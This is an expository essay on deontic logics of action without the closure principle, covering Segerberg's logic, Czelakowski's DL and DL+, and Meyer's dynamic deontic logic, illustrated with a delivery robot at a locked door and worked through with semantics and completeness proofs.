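# Deontic logics of action that reject the closure principle

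## What does it mean to say that whatever is not forbidden is permitted?

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians use the operators O for "it is obligatory", P for "it is permitted" and F for "it is forbidden" to work out what follows from a body of norms, such as those of morality, the law, a business or a security system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, philosophers noticed as early as the fourteenth century that the three notions behave much like necessity, possibility and impossibility. Ernst Mally built a first formal system in 1926, but it had the serious fault of making what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. The subject became established with Georg Henrik von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1956), an essay first published in 1951.

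The closure principle states that every action that is not forbidden is permitted. In symbols it is ¬Fα → Pα, where α stands for an action, ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then". The idea is older than the symbols and comes up often in legal theory. In 1982 Krister Segerberg, in *A Deontic Logic of Action*, called a normative system closed if it satisfies the principle and open if it does not. (Logicians also speak of closure when a set of norms contains everything that follows from it. That is a different matter.)

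An action that is neither permitted nor forbidden falls into a gap. Most deontic logic rules out gaps, largely because of how logicians chose their definitions and only partly because of arguments about actual cases. Gaps can seem odd, since someone who asks whether she may park here expects a yes or a no, and "neither" sounds like a failure to answer.

### Norms on states and norms on actions

The three operators can apply to either states of affairs or actions. "The door ought to be shut" is a norm on a state of affairs, while "Shut the door" is a norm on an action. If the wind blows the door shut, the first norm is met, but nobody has done what the second requires. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (2023) uses the customary labels "ought to be" and "ought to do" for these norms, and studies how they connect through the preconditions and effects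 of actions.

The notation shows whether the operator O applies to a sentence or to an action. In Op, p stands for a sentence, which is true or false. In Oα, α names an action, which an agent either performs or does not perform, and which is neither true nor false.

Von Wright began with actions. By an "act" he meant a kind of behaviour, such as theft or smoking, and not an individual instance of it. Much of the field later switched to sentences. In *Deontology of Compound Actions*, the Polish logician Janusz Czelakowski (2018) returns to actions and holds that they, and not states of affairs, are permitted, forbidden or obligatory. He had already described norms in *Action and Deontology* (2015) as directing actions and fixing the circumstances in which an agent may, must or must not perform them.

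Negation is one place where the choice matters. Any sentence has an obvious negation, but it is less clear what action "not ringing the bell" is, since a person can fail to ring by sleeping, leaving or knocking instead. Von Wright treated the negation of an act as another act, which an agent performs exactly when he does not perform the original. Not repaying a loan is then an act, so he could define "repaying is obligatory" as "not repaying is forbidden". Czelakowski defines obligation without negated actions. In his two logics of single-step actions, an action is obligatory in a state if the agent can perform it there and every way of leaving the state by some other action is blocked.

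### Why closure usually holds by definition

In standard deontic logic, the system that logicians cite and study most, the operators apply to sentences and only O is basic. The other two are abbreviations:

Pp = ¬O¬p  
Fp = O¬p

So "p is permitted" (Pp) is short for "it is not obligatory that not-p" (¬O¬p), and "p is forbidden" (Fp) is short for "it is obligatory that not-p" (O¬p). "p is not forbidden" (¬Fp) is therefore also short for ¬O¬p, and the closure principle amounts to the statement that ¬O¬p implies itself.

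The usual possible-worlds semantics gives the same result. Some possible worlds are acceptable relative to the actual world, meaning that everything obligatory in the actual world is true in them. A sentence is permitted if it is true in at least one acceptable world and forbidden if it is true in none, so every sentence is either permitted or forbidden.

Dropping an axiom therefore cannot remove closure from this system. Some philosophers reject the axiom that p and not-p cannot both be obligatory, because they believe in real moral dilemmas, but closure holds without it. In a dilemma, both p and not-p are forbidden, so each still has exactly one of the two statuses, forbidden or permitted.

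Merely moving from sentences to actions does not help either. Von Wright's logic is about actions, but it is as closed as standard deontic logic. He took permission as his one undefined notion and defined prohibition by remarking that an act which is not permitted "is called forbidden". When he says that theft is not permitted and hence forbidden, he is only applying this definition.

A logic with gaps therefore cannot define permission or prohibition as the absence of the other. Segerberg gave each its own condition. He treated an event as a set of possible outcomes and marked some outcomes as legal and others as illegal (none as both). An event is permitted if all its outcomes are legal and forbidden if all its outcomes are illegal. Neither condition is the negation of the other, so an event may be neither permitted nor forbidden.

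### The two halves of the biconditional

Once P and F are separate, the familiar equivalence Pα ↔ ¬Fα ("permitted if and only if not forbidden") contains two claims that need separate defences:

- Consistency, Pα → ¬Fα: no action is both permitted and forbidden.
- Closure, ¬Fα → Pα: no action is neither.

In 2018, Czelakowski uses "closure principle" for the whole equivalence, while the summary of *Action and Deontology* uses it only for the second half. The narrower use is more helpful because people who argue about the second half hardly dispute the first. Of his own two systems, DL keeps the equivalence and DL+ keeps only consistency.

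The halves are independent, because a rulebook can cover every case even if one clause allows what another bans, or it can avoid such clashes and leave cases out. Segerberg's logic breaks both halves. An event with some legal and some illegal outcomes is neither permitted nor forbidden. An impossible event is both, because it has no outcomes, which makes it trivially true that all of them are legal and that all of them are illegal. Segerberg saw that some readers would count this as a defect and showed how to define similar operators without it.

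Lawyers also use the maxim that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, which is often presented as the opposite of closure. English law has traditionally applied the closure maxim to citizens and this second maxim to public bodies. In classical logic, however, the two are equivalent. ¬Pα → Fα is the contrapositive of ¬Fα → Pα, and both rule out only actions that are neither permitted nor forbidden. The difference lies in the list that the law starts from. For citizens it lists prohibitions and permits everything else, while for public bodies it lists powers and forbids everything else. Both arrangements are closed, so a logic that allows actions with neither status rejects both maxims.

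### Action systems

To decide whether a given action falls into a gap, one needs a model of what actions do. Czelakowski's is an action system, which Mateusz Klonowski (2018), in *A formal theory of action*, his review of Czelakowski's book, sets out in its simplest form. It has three parts:

- a set of states, the ways things can stand at a moment;
- a set of atomic actions, meaning actions that the model treats as a single step;
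- a relation R between states, which marks the transitions that are allowed.

An atomic action is a set of pairs of states (before, after). If the pair (u, w) belongs to action A, then performing A in state u can bring about state w. A "before" state may be paired with several "after" states, because an agent does not always control how an action turns out. It may also be paired with none. Klonowski quotes Czelakowski's chess example, in which other pieces occupy every square that a white knight could move to. Moving the knight is impossible in that position, though the same action can still be performed elsewhere on the board.

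A(u) is the set of states that action A can lead to from state u, and R(u) is the set of states that may lawfully follow u. The lawful results of A in u are the states that belong to both sets, and the unlawful results are the states in A(u) that are not in R(u).

"Lawfully" is one of several readings of R. Czelakowski also lets the allowed transitions stand for what is physically possible, what a person can bring himself to do, what fits a social role, or what an employer's regulations or a religion allow. The difference between A and R matters most here on the legal reading, since people can and do carry out transitions that the law does not allow. For example, a driver can physically jump a red light, and that transition belongs to the action but not to R.

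A single R attaches lawfulness to the passage from one state to another, whichever action brings it about. If two actions lead from u to the same w, reaching w is lawful by both or unlawful by both. A modeller who wants to treat one route as lawful and the other as unlawful has to split w into two states by describing it in more detail. The 2018 paper is more flexible, because it gives each action its own set of permitted performances.

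### A robot at a locked door

Suppose a delivery robot without a key card stands in front of a locked door. Call this state w0. In state w1, the door is open but nobody has let the robot in. In state w2, the door is still shut, but someone inside knows the robot is there. The building's rules allow the robot to stay where it is or make itself known, but not to open the door uninvited, so R(w0) contains w0 and w2 but not w1.

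The robot can force the door, which leads to w1. It can ring, which leads to w2. It can wait, which leads back to w0. It can also try the handle, which leads either to w1, if the latch gives way, or to w2, if the rattling brings somebody to the door. The robot's repertoire also includes using a key card on the reader, but without a card that action has no outcome.

In a second state, v0, the robot stands at the same door and has found a card that a resident dropped. Using the card has exactly one result, v1, in which the robot has opened the door with somebody else's card. The rules do not allow that either, so v1 is not in R(v0).

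| State | Action | Possible results | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | force the door | w1 | none | w1 |
| w0 | ring | w2 | w2 | none |
| w0 | wait | w0 | w0 | none |
| w0 | try the handle | w1 or w2 | w2 | w1 |
| w0 | use the card | none | none | none |
| v0 | use the card | v1 | none | v1 |

Most of the table is the same under any sensible definition. Ringing and waiting are permitted in w0, forcing the door is forbidden there, and using the card is forbidden in v0. Neither ringing nor waiting is obligatory, since each is a lawful alternative to the other. Waiting has a result in the model, namely w0 itself, although it changes nothing and so might be confused with an action that has no result.

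The handle and the missing card are harder cases, for different reasons. An action might come to be neither forbidden nor permitted in at least three ways, and the robot example can illustrate all of them.

An action can have no possible effect in the present state. Using the card in w0, for example, has neither a lawful nor an unlawful result, but a logic with closure must still classify it as permitted or forbidden. Under the definitions in Czelakowski's 2018 paper, which keep closure, an action is permitted if it has at least one permitted performance from the present state and forbidden otherwise. Using the card is therefore forbidden both in v0, where the robot would be breaking a rule, and in w0, where it could not break the rule. DL+ requires only consistency, which allows an action to be neither permitted nor forbidden.

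An action, such as trying the handle, can also have both lawful and unlawful results. If permission requires every result to be lawful, as Segerberg's does, the robot is not permitted to try the handle. If prohibition requires every result to be unlawful, the robot is not prohibited from trying it either. Here the robot can act, but it cannot choose between w1 and w2. Under the 2018 definitions, one lawful result is enough for permission, so trying the handle is permitted.

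Finally, there may be no norm that covers the action. Suppose the robot could photograph the doorway, but the building's rules cover only entry. Whether it may take the picture depends partly on whether a norm must grant permission (explicit permission) or the absence of a prohibition is enough (tacit permission). An action system cannot represent this gap directly, because every transition either belongs to R or does not. The modeller must therefore decide whether taking the photograph is permitted, even though the rules don't cover it.

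Segerberg's models allow outcomes that are neither legal nor illegal, but he proved that no formula of his logic can detect them. Replacing each unclassified outcome with two copies, one legal and one illegal, leaves the truth value of every formula unchanged. The logic therefore cannot distinguish an action that no norm covers from an action with both legal and illegal outcomes. The difference matters to someone running the building, because a rule about cameras would settle whether the photograph is permitted, whereas rules already cover every possible outcome for the robot at the handle. The robot in w0 has a different problem, since it has no key card and no rule about key cards would give it one.

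## How does a logic of action work without the closure principle?

The robot without a key card can neither break nor obey a rule by using the card. A logic can give this action no status by changing only one axiom. Czelakowski presents two logics, DL and DL+, in *Action and Deontology*, the fourth chapter of his 2015 book *Freedom and Enforcement in Action*. They share a language and all but one axiom, so any difference between them comes from closure.

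### Half an axiom

The formulas of both systems start from Oα, Pα and Fα, where α names a single-step action. "Not" and "if ... then" join these into longer formulas, and "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) are abbreviations. Both systems contain classical propositional logic, the ordinary logic of these connectives, in which every formula is either true or false. According to Klonowski's review, *A formal theory of action*, DL has three axiom schemata for this classical part, two for the deontic operators, and one rule of inference, modus ponens, which allows the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. (A schema is a pattern that becomes an axiom once a particular action or formula fills the blank.)

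| | DL | DL+ |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's Principle | Oα → Pα | Oα → Pα |
| Permission and prohibition | Pα ↔ ¬Fα | Pα → ¬Fα |

Every theorem of DL+ is also a theorem of DL, because Pα → ¬Fα is half of DL's equivalence Pα ↔ ¬Fα. Adding the other half, ¬Fα → Pα, to DL+ gives DL.

In DL, Fα is equivalent to ¬Pα, so the symbol F is dispensable. In DL+, Fα still implies ¬Pα, but ¬Pα does not imply Fα, so proving that an action is not permitted does not prove that it is forbidden. Obligation excludes prohibition in both systems, since Oα implies Pα, and Pα implies ¬Fα.

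If an action α is neither permitted nor forbidden in DL+, then Pα and Fα are both false. Every formula still has a truth value despite this gap. Pα ∨ ¬Pα is a theorem, as in any classical system, but Pα ∨ Fα is not.

Kant's Principle takes its name from ethics, where, as Czelakowski notes, it usually means that whatever is morally obligatory for an agent must be within the agent's ability. His axiom mentions permission instead of ability. The two are connected in an action system because an action with no possible result has no lawful result either. If permission requires a lawful result, whatever is obligatory is also possible.

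### When the formulas are true

The axioms relate the statuses to one another, but a model is needed to determine which actions have them. A model here is an action system together with a valuation, which assigns a set of state pairs to each action symbol. Czelakowski (2015), in *Elementary Action Systems*, calls this treatment of atomic actions as sets of pairs purely extensional. Two descriptions that cover the same pairs therefore describe the same action.

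Let A be the set of pairs that the valuation assigns to α, and let u be a state. The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap of two sets, ∅ for the empty set, and ⊆ for "is contained in".

- Pα is true at u if A(u) ∩ R(u) ≠ ∅. The action has at least one lawful result.
- Fα is true at u in DL if A(u) ∩ R(u) = ∅. The action has no lawful result.
- Fα is true at u in DL+ if A(u) ≠ ∅ and A(u) ∩ R(u) = ∅. The action has results, and none of them is lawful.
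- Oα is true at u if A(u) ∩ R(u) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ⊆ A(u). The action has a lawful result, and every lawful transition from u is a performance of it.

These four clauses are a reconstruction. They fit the axioms of both systems and Czelakowski's prose account of obligation, but the axioms alone do not determine them. The clause for F in DL+ is the least certain.

That clause keeps DL's requirement and adds that the action must be able to have some result. An action is then neither permitted nor forbidden exactly when A(u) is empty. If A(u) has members, the action is permitted if at least one of them is lawful and forbidden if none is. The formula Pα ∨ Fα is a theorem of DL, but in DL+ it is true exactly when the action can have some result in the present state.

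In Segerberg's logic, an impossible event is trivially both permitted and forbidden. Requiring at least one result also prevents this. DL prevents it instead by classifying every action without a lawful result as forbidden.

Other clauses would also satisfy the DL+ axioms. Under Segerberg's conditions, with the added requirement of at least one result, no action could be both permitted and forbidden, so Pα → ¬Fα would still hold. But trying the handle would now also be neither permitted nor forbidden, as in the missing-card example. The axioms allow such gaps but do not determine which actions fall into them. Czelakowski also mentions a more refined framework without closure, which extends the semantics of DL+ and uses two transition relations between states. With two relations, a modeller could, for instance, mark some transitions as lawful and others as unlawful and leave the rest unmarked,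 which would create another source of gaps.

### The robot's statuses

Since R(w0) = {w0, w2} and v1 is not in R(v0), the clauses give the robot's actions these statuses:

| State | Action | Possible results | Status in DL | Status in DL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | force the door | w1 | forbidden | forbidden |
| w0 | ring | w2 | permitted | permitted |
| w0 | wait | w0 | permitted | permitted |
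| w0 | try the handle | w1 or w2 | permitted | permitted |
| w0 | use the card | none | forbidden | neither |
| v0 | use the card | v1 | forbidden | forbidden |

Only the missing card changes status. DL puts it in the same class as the stolen card, and no other formula of DL could distinguish them. The clauses of DL depend on an action's lawful results and on nothing else about it. Even R(u) ⊆ A(u) requires only that the action's lawful results include every member of R(u). Adding unlawful results to an action, or removing them, therefore doesn't change the truth of any formula in DL.

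The clauses of DL+ depend on one more fact, whether A(u) is empty. This distinguishes using the card in w0 from using it in v0, but it doesn't distinguish ringing from trying the handle. Both have results, and w2 is the only lawful result of each, so the two actions have the same status in DL+ even though only trying the handle can have an unlawful result. Logics that distinguish them need different definitions of permission or prohibition.

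If every action in a model has some result in every state, the two clauses for F coincide and closure holds again. The deterministic models that Czelakowski uses in 2018 meet this condition, since each action leads from each state to exactly one state. A modeller can also remove a gap by redescribing the action. If "use the card" means "go through the motions at the reader, with or without a card", it leads from w0 back to w0, and DL+ classes it as permitted, as it does waiting.

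### What obligation amounts to

Czelakowski's condition for obligation is that the action is performable and all ways of leaving the state by other actions are blocked. He compares this to Leo Apostel's 1960 remark that an act is obligatory if no other act is equally good or better.

"Performable" is a technical term here. In *A formal theory of action*, a possible performance can be realised in an action system only if the transition relation R allows the passage. On the legal reading of R, a performable action is therefore one with a lawful result. The clause for P requires such a result, so Kant's Principle follows directly.

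Nothing is obligatory for the robot in w0, since no single action can lead to both lawful results. Suppose the building's managers change the rules so that a robot at a locked door has to make itself known at once. Now R(w0) = {w2}, so waiting becomes forbidden and ringing becomes obligatory. But trying the handle also becomes obligatory, because its possible results, w1 and w2, include the only lawful one.

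This result makes more sense given that actions are sets of pairs. The step from w0 to w2 belongs to both ringing and trying the handle, so a robot that takes it has, in the model, performed both. The result seems wrong because the robot may end up in w1 with the door open and a rule broken, but an action is "obligatory" in this semantics when every lawful step is a performance of it, even if some performances are unlawful.

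One could avoid the result by taking "other actions" more literally. On this reading, an action is obligatory only if every different action in the system has no lawful result. Ringing and trying the handle would then be alternatives to each other, and neither would be obligatory. This is perhaps closer to Apostel's remark, but it does not fit the axioms. If α is obligatory on the literal reading, any permitted action β must be the same action as α, since every different one is blocked, and so β is obligatory too. The formula

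(Oα ∧ Pβ) → Oβ

would therefore be true in every model. Yet neither DL nor DL+ can prove it, because none of their deontic axioms connects two actions. Czelakowski reports completeness theorems for both systems, which means that whatever is true in all their models has a proof. The clause R(u) ⊆ A(u) is compatible with completeness, as will appear below, and the literal reading is not.

In DL+, obligation requires the alternatives to be blocked, though not necessarily forbidden. If every alternative had to be forbidden, even a robot that could not reach the handle would not be obliged to ring. The robot cannot use the missing card, but doing so is not forbidden in DL+, so it would count as an open alternative.

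The other half of the clause, that the action must have a lawful result, matters when no transition from u is lawful. R(u) is then empty, and the empty set is contained in every set, so without this requirement every action would be obligatory at u and none permitted, contrary to Kant's Principle. With the requirement, no action is obligatory at u. Every action is forbidden there in DL, and every action that can have a result is forbidden in DL+.

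### Two short proofs

Pα → ¬Fα holds throughout DL+. If Pα is true at a state u, then by the clause for P, some state w belongs to both A(u) and R(u). Fα requires that no state belong to both, so Fα is false at u and ¬Fα is true. Kant's Principle also holds, because the clause for O contains the clause for P. The classical axioms are true at every state, and modus ponens never leads from true formulas to a false one. DL+ is therefore sound, meaning that every theorem is true at every state of every model.

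The robot's card is a counterexample to the closure principle, ¬Fα → Pα. Let α be using the card, so that A(w0) = ∅. Pα is false at w0 because the action has no lawful result, and Fα is false there because the action has no result at all. So ¬Fα → Pα is false at w0. Since every theorem of DL+ is true at every state, ¬Fα → Pα is not a theorem. The same argument works without the door or the building's rules, in a model with one state and one action to which the valuation assigns no pairs.

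Another principle becomes doubtful along with closure. *Action and Deontology* has a connective, ∠, that links a specific action to a more general one, and under one of its axioms, prohibiting the general action also prohibits the specific one. In Czelakowski's example, if killing is forbidden, so is killing in self-defence. He finds no paradox in this as long as both are atomic actions, but he doubts the axiom for compound ones.

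If ∠ means that all the pairs of the specific action are also pairs of the general one, as the example suggests, the clauses of DL support his axiom, because an action whose results are all unlawful cannot have a more specific version with a lawful result. The clauses of DL+ support it only if the specific action can have a result in the present state. Suppose "open the door" contains the passage from w0 to w1 and the passage from v0 to v1, and opening the door is forbidden in w0. Using the card, which contains only the passage from v0 to v1, is a specific way of opening the door, but it has no result in w0 and so is not forbidden there. Without the added condition, DL+ guarantees only that if the general action is forbidden, the specific one is not permitted.

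### Completeness in a single state

Soundness guarantees that every formula DL+ proves is true at all states of all models, and completeness is the converse. Because the language is so simple, the completeness proof needs only models with one state.

For a single action α, the formulas Oα, Pα and Fα can each be true or false, which makes eight combinations. Kant's Principle excludes the two in which Oα is true and Pα is false. Consistency excludes the two in which Pα and Fα are both true, which leaves four.

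Now take a state u from which three states can follow, s1, s2 and t, and let only s1 and s2 be lawful. Each of the four combinations corresponds to a choice of results for α:

| Status of α at u | Oα | Pα | Fα | A(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obligatory | true | true | false | {s1, s2} |
| permitted but not obligatory | false | true | false | {s1} |
| forbidden | false | false | true | {t} |
| neither permitted nor forbidden | false | false | false | ∅ |

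R(u) is the same in every row, so the modeller can choose the results of each action separately. Any number of actions can therefore have any statuses that the axioms allow at the single state u.

Suppose DL+ cannot prove some formula φ. Then some assignment of truth values obeys the deontic axioms and makes φ false. Otherwise φ would follow from those axioms by classical logic, and DL+ could prove it. For each action in φ, we choose the results that the table lists for the status this assignment gives the action. Every Oα, Pα and Fα in φ then has its assigned truth value at u, so φ is false there. Any formula that DL+ cannot prove is therefore false at some state of some model, so DL+ is complete.

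For example, let α be obligatory and β permitted but not obligatory. The table gives A(u) = {s1, s2} for α and {s1} for β. The formula (Oα ∧ Pβ) → Oβ is false at u, whereas the literal reading of obligation would have made it true everywhere.

The state needs two lawful successors because with only one, every permitted action would lead to it and would also be obligatory. It needs the unlawful successor t because a forbidden action in DL+ must have a result. The same argument works in DL with three rows and without t, because an action with no result already counts as forbidden there.

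DL thus has three possible statuses per action and DL+ has four, so n actions have 3ⁿ patterns of statuses in DL and 4ⁿ in DL+. The robot has five actions, so DL allows 243 patterns and DL+ allows 1,024, out of the 32,768 possible without any deontic axioms. Because the number of patterns is finite, we can test mechanically whether a formula is a theorem by listing every pattern for the actions in it and checking whether the formula is true in all of them. According to *A formal theory of action*, the book supplies an effective method for determining the theorems of its basic logic, and a table of this kind is one such method. The test always ends, but the table grows fast as the number of actions rises.

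### What the language leaves out

Completeness is easy to prove here because the formulas can express so little. One state was enough because no formula compares two states. O, P and F apply only to names of actions, and Pα is a sentence, so OPα is not a formula, and the logic cannot express that the managers are obliged to permit something.

The language also cannot express that, after ringing, the robot is permitted to enter. A model can contain the relevant facts, since R may allow the robot to pass from w2, where someone inside knows it is there, to a further state in which it has gone in. But each formula describes the statuses of actions in one state, and the language cannot refer to the state that an action leads to. Dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to prove that programs are correct, does have formulas about what holds after an action, and John-Jules Meyer built a deontic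 logic on it in the 1980s. DL and DL+ also treat actions as sets of state pairs, but they lack those formulas. They also deal only with single steps, so a plan with several steps needs further definitions.

The language also can't express conditions, because it has variables for actions but none for sentences. "If the fire alarm is ringing, leaving is obligatory", for example, contains an ordinary sentence about the alarm. Sentence variables would be easy to add, and Czelakowski notes that this can be done in the similar language of his 2018 paper. His book also has a separate notation for conditional norms, in which an obligatory norm is a triple (φ, α, !) of a condition, an action and a sign for the kind of norm. *Action and Deontology* gives the reading "φ, therefore perform α!".

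The logic does not represent agents either. Suppose the resident may use the card and the robot may not. Pα cannot be true for one and false for the other in the same state, so the modeller has to introduce two actions, "the resident uses the card" and "the robot uses the card". The logic cannot express that these are the same kind of act by different agents.

*A formal theory of action* points out that elementary action systems omit time, place, the order of actions and the agents' knowledge. A modeller can build some of this into the states. For instance, a rule against ringing twice requires different states for a robot that has rung and one that has not. The book's more systematic remedy is the situational action system, which pairs each state with a label for context such as time or location.

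The book likewise adds probabilities to action systems to measure how performable an action is. The clauses for DL and DL+ do not use these probabilities, so trying the handle is permitted in w0 whether the latch gives way once in a thousand attempts or in all but one of them.

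## Should an action that can have no effect be permitted, forbidden or neither?

DL and DL+ disagree about the missing card because, when there is nothing to count, any claim about "all" is trivially true and any claim about "some" is false. If a woman owns no umbrellas, it is true that all her umbrellas are red, and also that they are all green, but false that some umbrella of hers is red. Similarly, if an action has no possible result, all its results are lawful and all are unlawful, but it has no lawful result and no unlawful one.

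Czelakowski distinguishes two kinds of permission and two kinds of prohibition, marked ∃ ("some") and ∀ ("all"). He applies them to actions that an agent can carry out in several ways, but they work equally well for the several results of a single step. An action is then ∃-permitted in u if at least one state in A(u) is lawful and ∀-permitted if every state in A(u) is. It is ∃-forbidden if at least one state in A(u) is unlawful and ∀-forbidden if every one is.

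These options make four pairings. DL+ is a fifth case because its prohibition requires that the action have at least one result and that every result be unlawful. The verdicts in the table are derived from these definitions rather than quoted from the literature.

| Permission | Prohibition | No possible result | Both lawful and unlawful results | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃ | ∀ | forbidden | permitted | DL, Meyer |
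| ∀ | ∃ | permitted | forbidden | definable in Segerberg |
| ∀ | ∀ | both | neither | Segerberg |
| ∃ | ∃ | neither | both | definable in Segerberg |
| ∃ | ∀, with at least one result | neither | permitted | DL+ |

All five agree that an action that has results is permitted if all of them are lawful and forbidden if all of them are unlawful. Closure holds when either permission or prohibition is defined with ∃ and the other with ∀, because "not every result is unlawful" is equivalent to "some result is lawful". This is true even of an action with no results, since both phrases are then false.

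Segerberg takes ∀-permission and ∀-prohibition as basic, but he also defines weak permission as the absence of prohibition and weak prohibition as the absence of permission. If every outcome is either legal or illegal, the weak notions are ∃-permission and ∃-prohibition. His logic can then express all four pairings of a permission with a prohibition, so two people could accept all its theorems and still disagree about which operator should be called "forbidden".

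### Prohibition as certain violation

John-Jules Meyer's 1988 dynamic deontic logic belongs with DL in the table, although it looks quite different. In *How to build a deontic action logic*, Kulicki and Trypuz distinguish two ways of joining deontic logic to dynamic logic. One takes some deontic operators as basic, while the other, which Meyer uses, defines all of them in terms of the dynamic operators and the notion of a violation.

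In dynamic logic, [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible performance of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. Let V be the sentence "a violation has occurred". Meyer's definitions are then:

Fα = [α]V  
Pα = ¬Fα = ⟨α⟩¬V  
Oα = F(not-α) = [not-α]V

An action is forbidden if all its results are violations, permitted if at least one is not, and obligatory if doing anything else can only result in a violation. Using a missing card has no results, so it is vacuously true that all its results are violations, and the action is forbidden.

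But Meyer's language can express something that the language of DL cannot. Let ⊤ be any sentence that is always true. Then ⟨α⟩⊤ is true exactly when α can have some result, and [α]V ∧ ⟨α⟩⊤ means "α is possible and bound to be a violation". This formula expresses the prohibition of DL+ in a logic that keeps the closure principle for its own F.

Closed logics do not all agree about impossible actions. In some, whether an action is permitted does not depend on its results. Kulicki and Trypuz describe a three-valued logic by Jerzy Kalinowski and Mark Fisher in which every action is good, neutral or bad. Bad actions are forbidden and the others are permitted. Tables give the value of refraining from an action and of doing two actions at once. Refraining from a neutral action is neutral, and so is a combination of two neutral actions. Doing something neutral while refraining from it is therefore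 permitted, even though nobody can do it. Refraining from a good action is bad, and so is combining a good action with a bad one. This means that doing something good while refraining from it, which is equally impossible, is forbidden.

Kulicki and Trypuz also sketch a four-valued alternative, in which a mixture of good and bad elements has its own value and counts as permitted. In this version, every combination of doing an action and refraining from it is permitted. This result follows from how the tables happen to be defined and is hardly an argument about impossible actions, but it shows that closure alone does not decide between the two verdicts.

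Czelakowski (2018) models a compound action as a set of sequences of steps, each sequence being one way to carry the action out. He allows the set to be empty, which gives the extreme case of an action that nothing would count as carrying out. It is a theorem of his system that this empty action is not permitted, so by closure it is forbidden in every state. Under ∀-permission and ∃-prohibition, which he also discusses, it would be permitted in every state. The empty sequence, which amounts to doing nothing, leads back to the present state and is permitted wherever the model allows the agent to stay in that state, so neither verdict applies to it.

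### "You cannot" and "you may not"

In DL, opening a door has the same status for a robot that is not permitted to open it and for one that is unable to. The first robot needs consent or a change in the rules, while the second needs a card. People who read the status of an action usually want to do something about it, but here they can't tell from it which remedy to choose.

The confusion can be worse when the rules permit the action. Suppose the robot has its own card, which is back at the charging station, and the rules allow robots to use their own cards. Using that card has no possible result in w0, so it is forbidden in DL. An engineer who saw "forbidden" in the robot's log would look for a rule against using the card and find only the rule that allows it.

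Czelakowski (2018) accepts a consequence of this kind. One of his examples is a man's morning routine, a compound action made up of washing, shaving and so on in various orders. He counts the routine as forbidden if the man can perform none of the sequences in it, and he thinks the example supports definitions that keep closure. This is reasonable if R stands for physical possibility, which is one of the readings he allows, because "forbidden" then means "impossible". It is much less reasonable on the legal reading, because a man who cannot shave because both his arms are in plaster has not been forbidden to shave.

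The other main argument for a gap is that neither prohibiting nor permitting an impossible action helps to guide an agent. A prohibition guides an agent by removing an option. If the agent never had the option and knows the facts, it will behave the same way with or without the prohibition. Permission to do the impossible is also useless. It could even do harm, since a robot that picks at random from its permitted actions may pick one that it cannot perform.

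The argument from "cannot" and "may not" supports a separate status for impossible actions, but that status need not be "neither". If permission and prohibition are both defined with ∀, only an impossible action can be both permitted and forbidden. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (Castro, Cassano and colleagues, 2019) adopts Segerberg's logic on this understanding. In one respect, Segerberg's logic does better than DL+. There are four kinds of action: those with no results, only lawful results, only unlawful results, or some of each. Two operators, one for permission and one for prohibition, give four combinations, and using ∀ for both, or ∃ for both, gives each kind of action its own combination. DL+ gives an action with mixed results the same status as one with only lawful results.

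Segerberg also has a good reason for treating an impossible action as both permitted and forbidden. In his logic, a more specific version of an action is permitted if the action is permitted, and likewise for forbidden actions. Ringing while not ringing is a more specific version of ringing, so it is permitted if ringing is. Similarly, forcing the door while not forcing it is forbidden if forcing the door is. Both descriptions pick out the same impossible event, so that event has both statuses.

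Segerberg's amended operators instead exclude the impossible action, leaving it neither permitted nor forbidden, as DL+ does. This creates an exception to inheritance. "Ring or use the missing card" has only lawful results and is still permitted under the amended definition, but using the card, one of its two options, is not permitted. DL+ has a similar exception for prohibitions, as the last section showed with opening the door.

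A defender of closure can also reply that DL merely lacks vocabulary. If one adds a symbol for "α can have some result", as Meyer's language in effect does, DL can distinguish the missing card from the stolen one without giving up anything. This reply seems right, so the expressive argument counts against DL as it stands, but not against closure. The remaining disagreement is about which of two definable notions to call "forbidden", and that choice has to rest mainly on the argument about guidance.

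### Attempts that are bound to fail

English criminal law can punish a thief who reaches into an empty pocket. The theft was impossible because there was nothing to steal, yet it seems perverse to deny that he was doing something forbidden. The rule against theft might also have stopped him, because he did not know that the pocket was empty, so a prohibition could guide someone even when the prohibited action is impossible.

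The best reply is that attempting to open the door is a different action from opening it, and it has results. Suppose the robot holds a blank piece of plastic to the card reader. This leads from w0 to a new state, w3, in which the door is still shut and the robot has tampered with the reader. If R(w0) does not contain w3, the attempt is forbidden in DL+, although opening the door with the missing card is not. The modeller must treat w3 and w0 as distinct states, since otherwise the attempt would have the same lawful result as waiting.

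This deals with the verdict on the thief but leaves two problems. First, nothing in DL+ connects the status of an attempt with the status of the completed action, so a modeller has to add the ban on attempts separately. Second, the thief who holds back because "stealing is forbidden" is relying on a false belief that he could steal something, not thinking about attempts. The claim about guidance therefore has to be narrowed to say that a prohibition with nothing to prohibit cannot guide anyone who knows that it has nothing to prohibit. Since action systems leave out what agents know, DL+ cannot represent the difference between this thief and a better-informed one.

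Much depends on what one takes an action to be. Kulicki and Trypuz list several definitions from the literature, including a transition between states, a bodily movement and an agent's trying. The missing card is a problem if actions are transitions between states. But if actions are tryings, an agent can perform almost any of them at almost any time, so few gaps of this kind remain.

### Bans made before anyone can break them

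Many countries prohibit the reproductive cloning of human beings, which nobody is known to have achieved. Legislators wanted the ban in place before the technique arrived. But if an action is forbidden only once somebody can perform it, the ban would seem to forbid nothing until cloning was possible, which is too late for that purpose.

But a rule can be in force without applying to anything that an agent can currently do. The robot's building already has the rule about other people's cards while the robot is in w0. In the model, the rule consists in the absence of the pair (v0, v1) from R, and that pair is absent whichever state the robot is in. The formula Fα, evaluated at w0, is instead about the options in w0. Von Wright made a similar distinction in his Gifford Lectures, where he held that a norm that states no special conditions still applies only when there is an opportunity for the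 action that it commands, permits or prohibits.

DL forbids using a resident's card in w0, before the robot finds one. The lawgiver wants this result, but DL gives it for the wrong reason. The verdict in w0 would be the same if the building repealed its rule about other people's cards, and DL also forbids the robot from using its own card in w0, which no lawgiver has banned.

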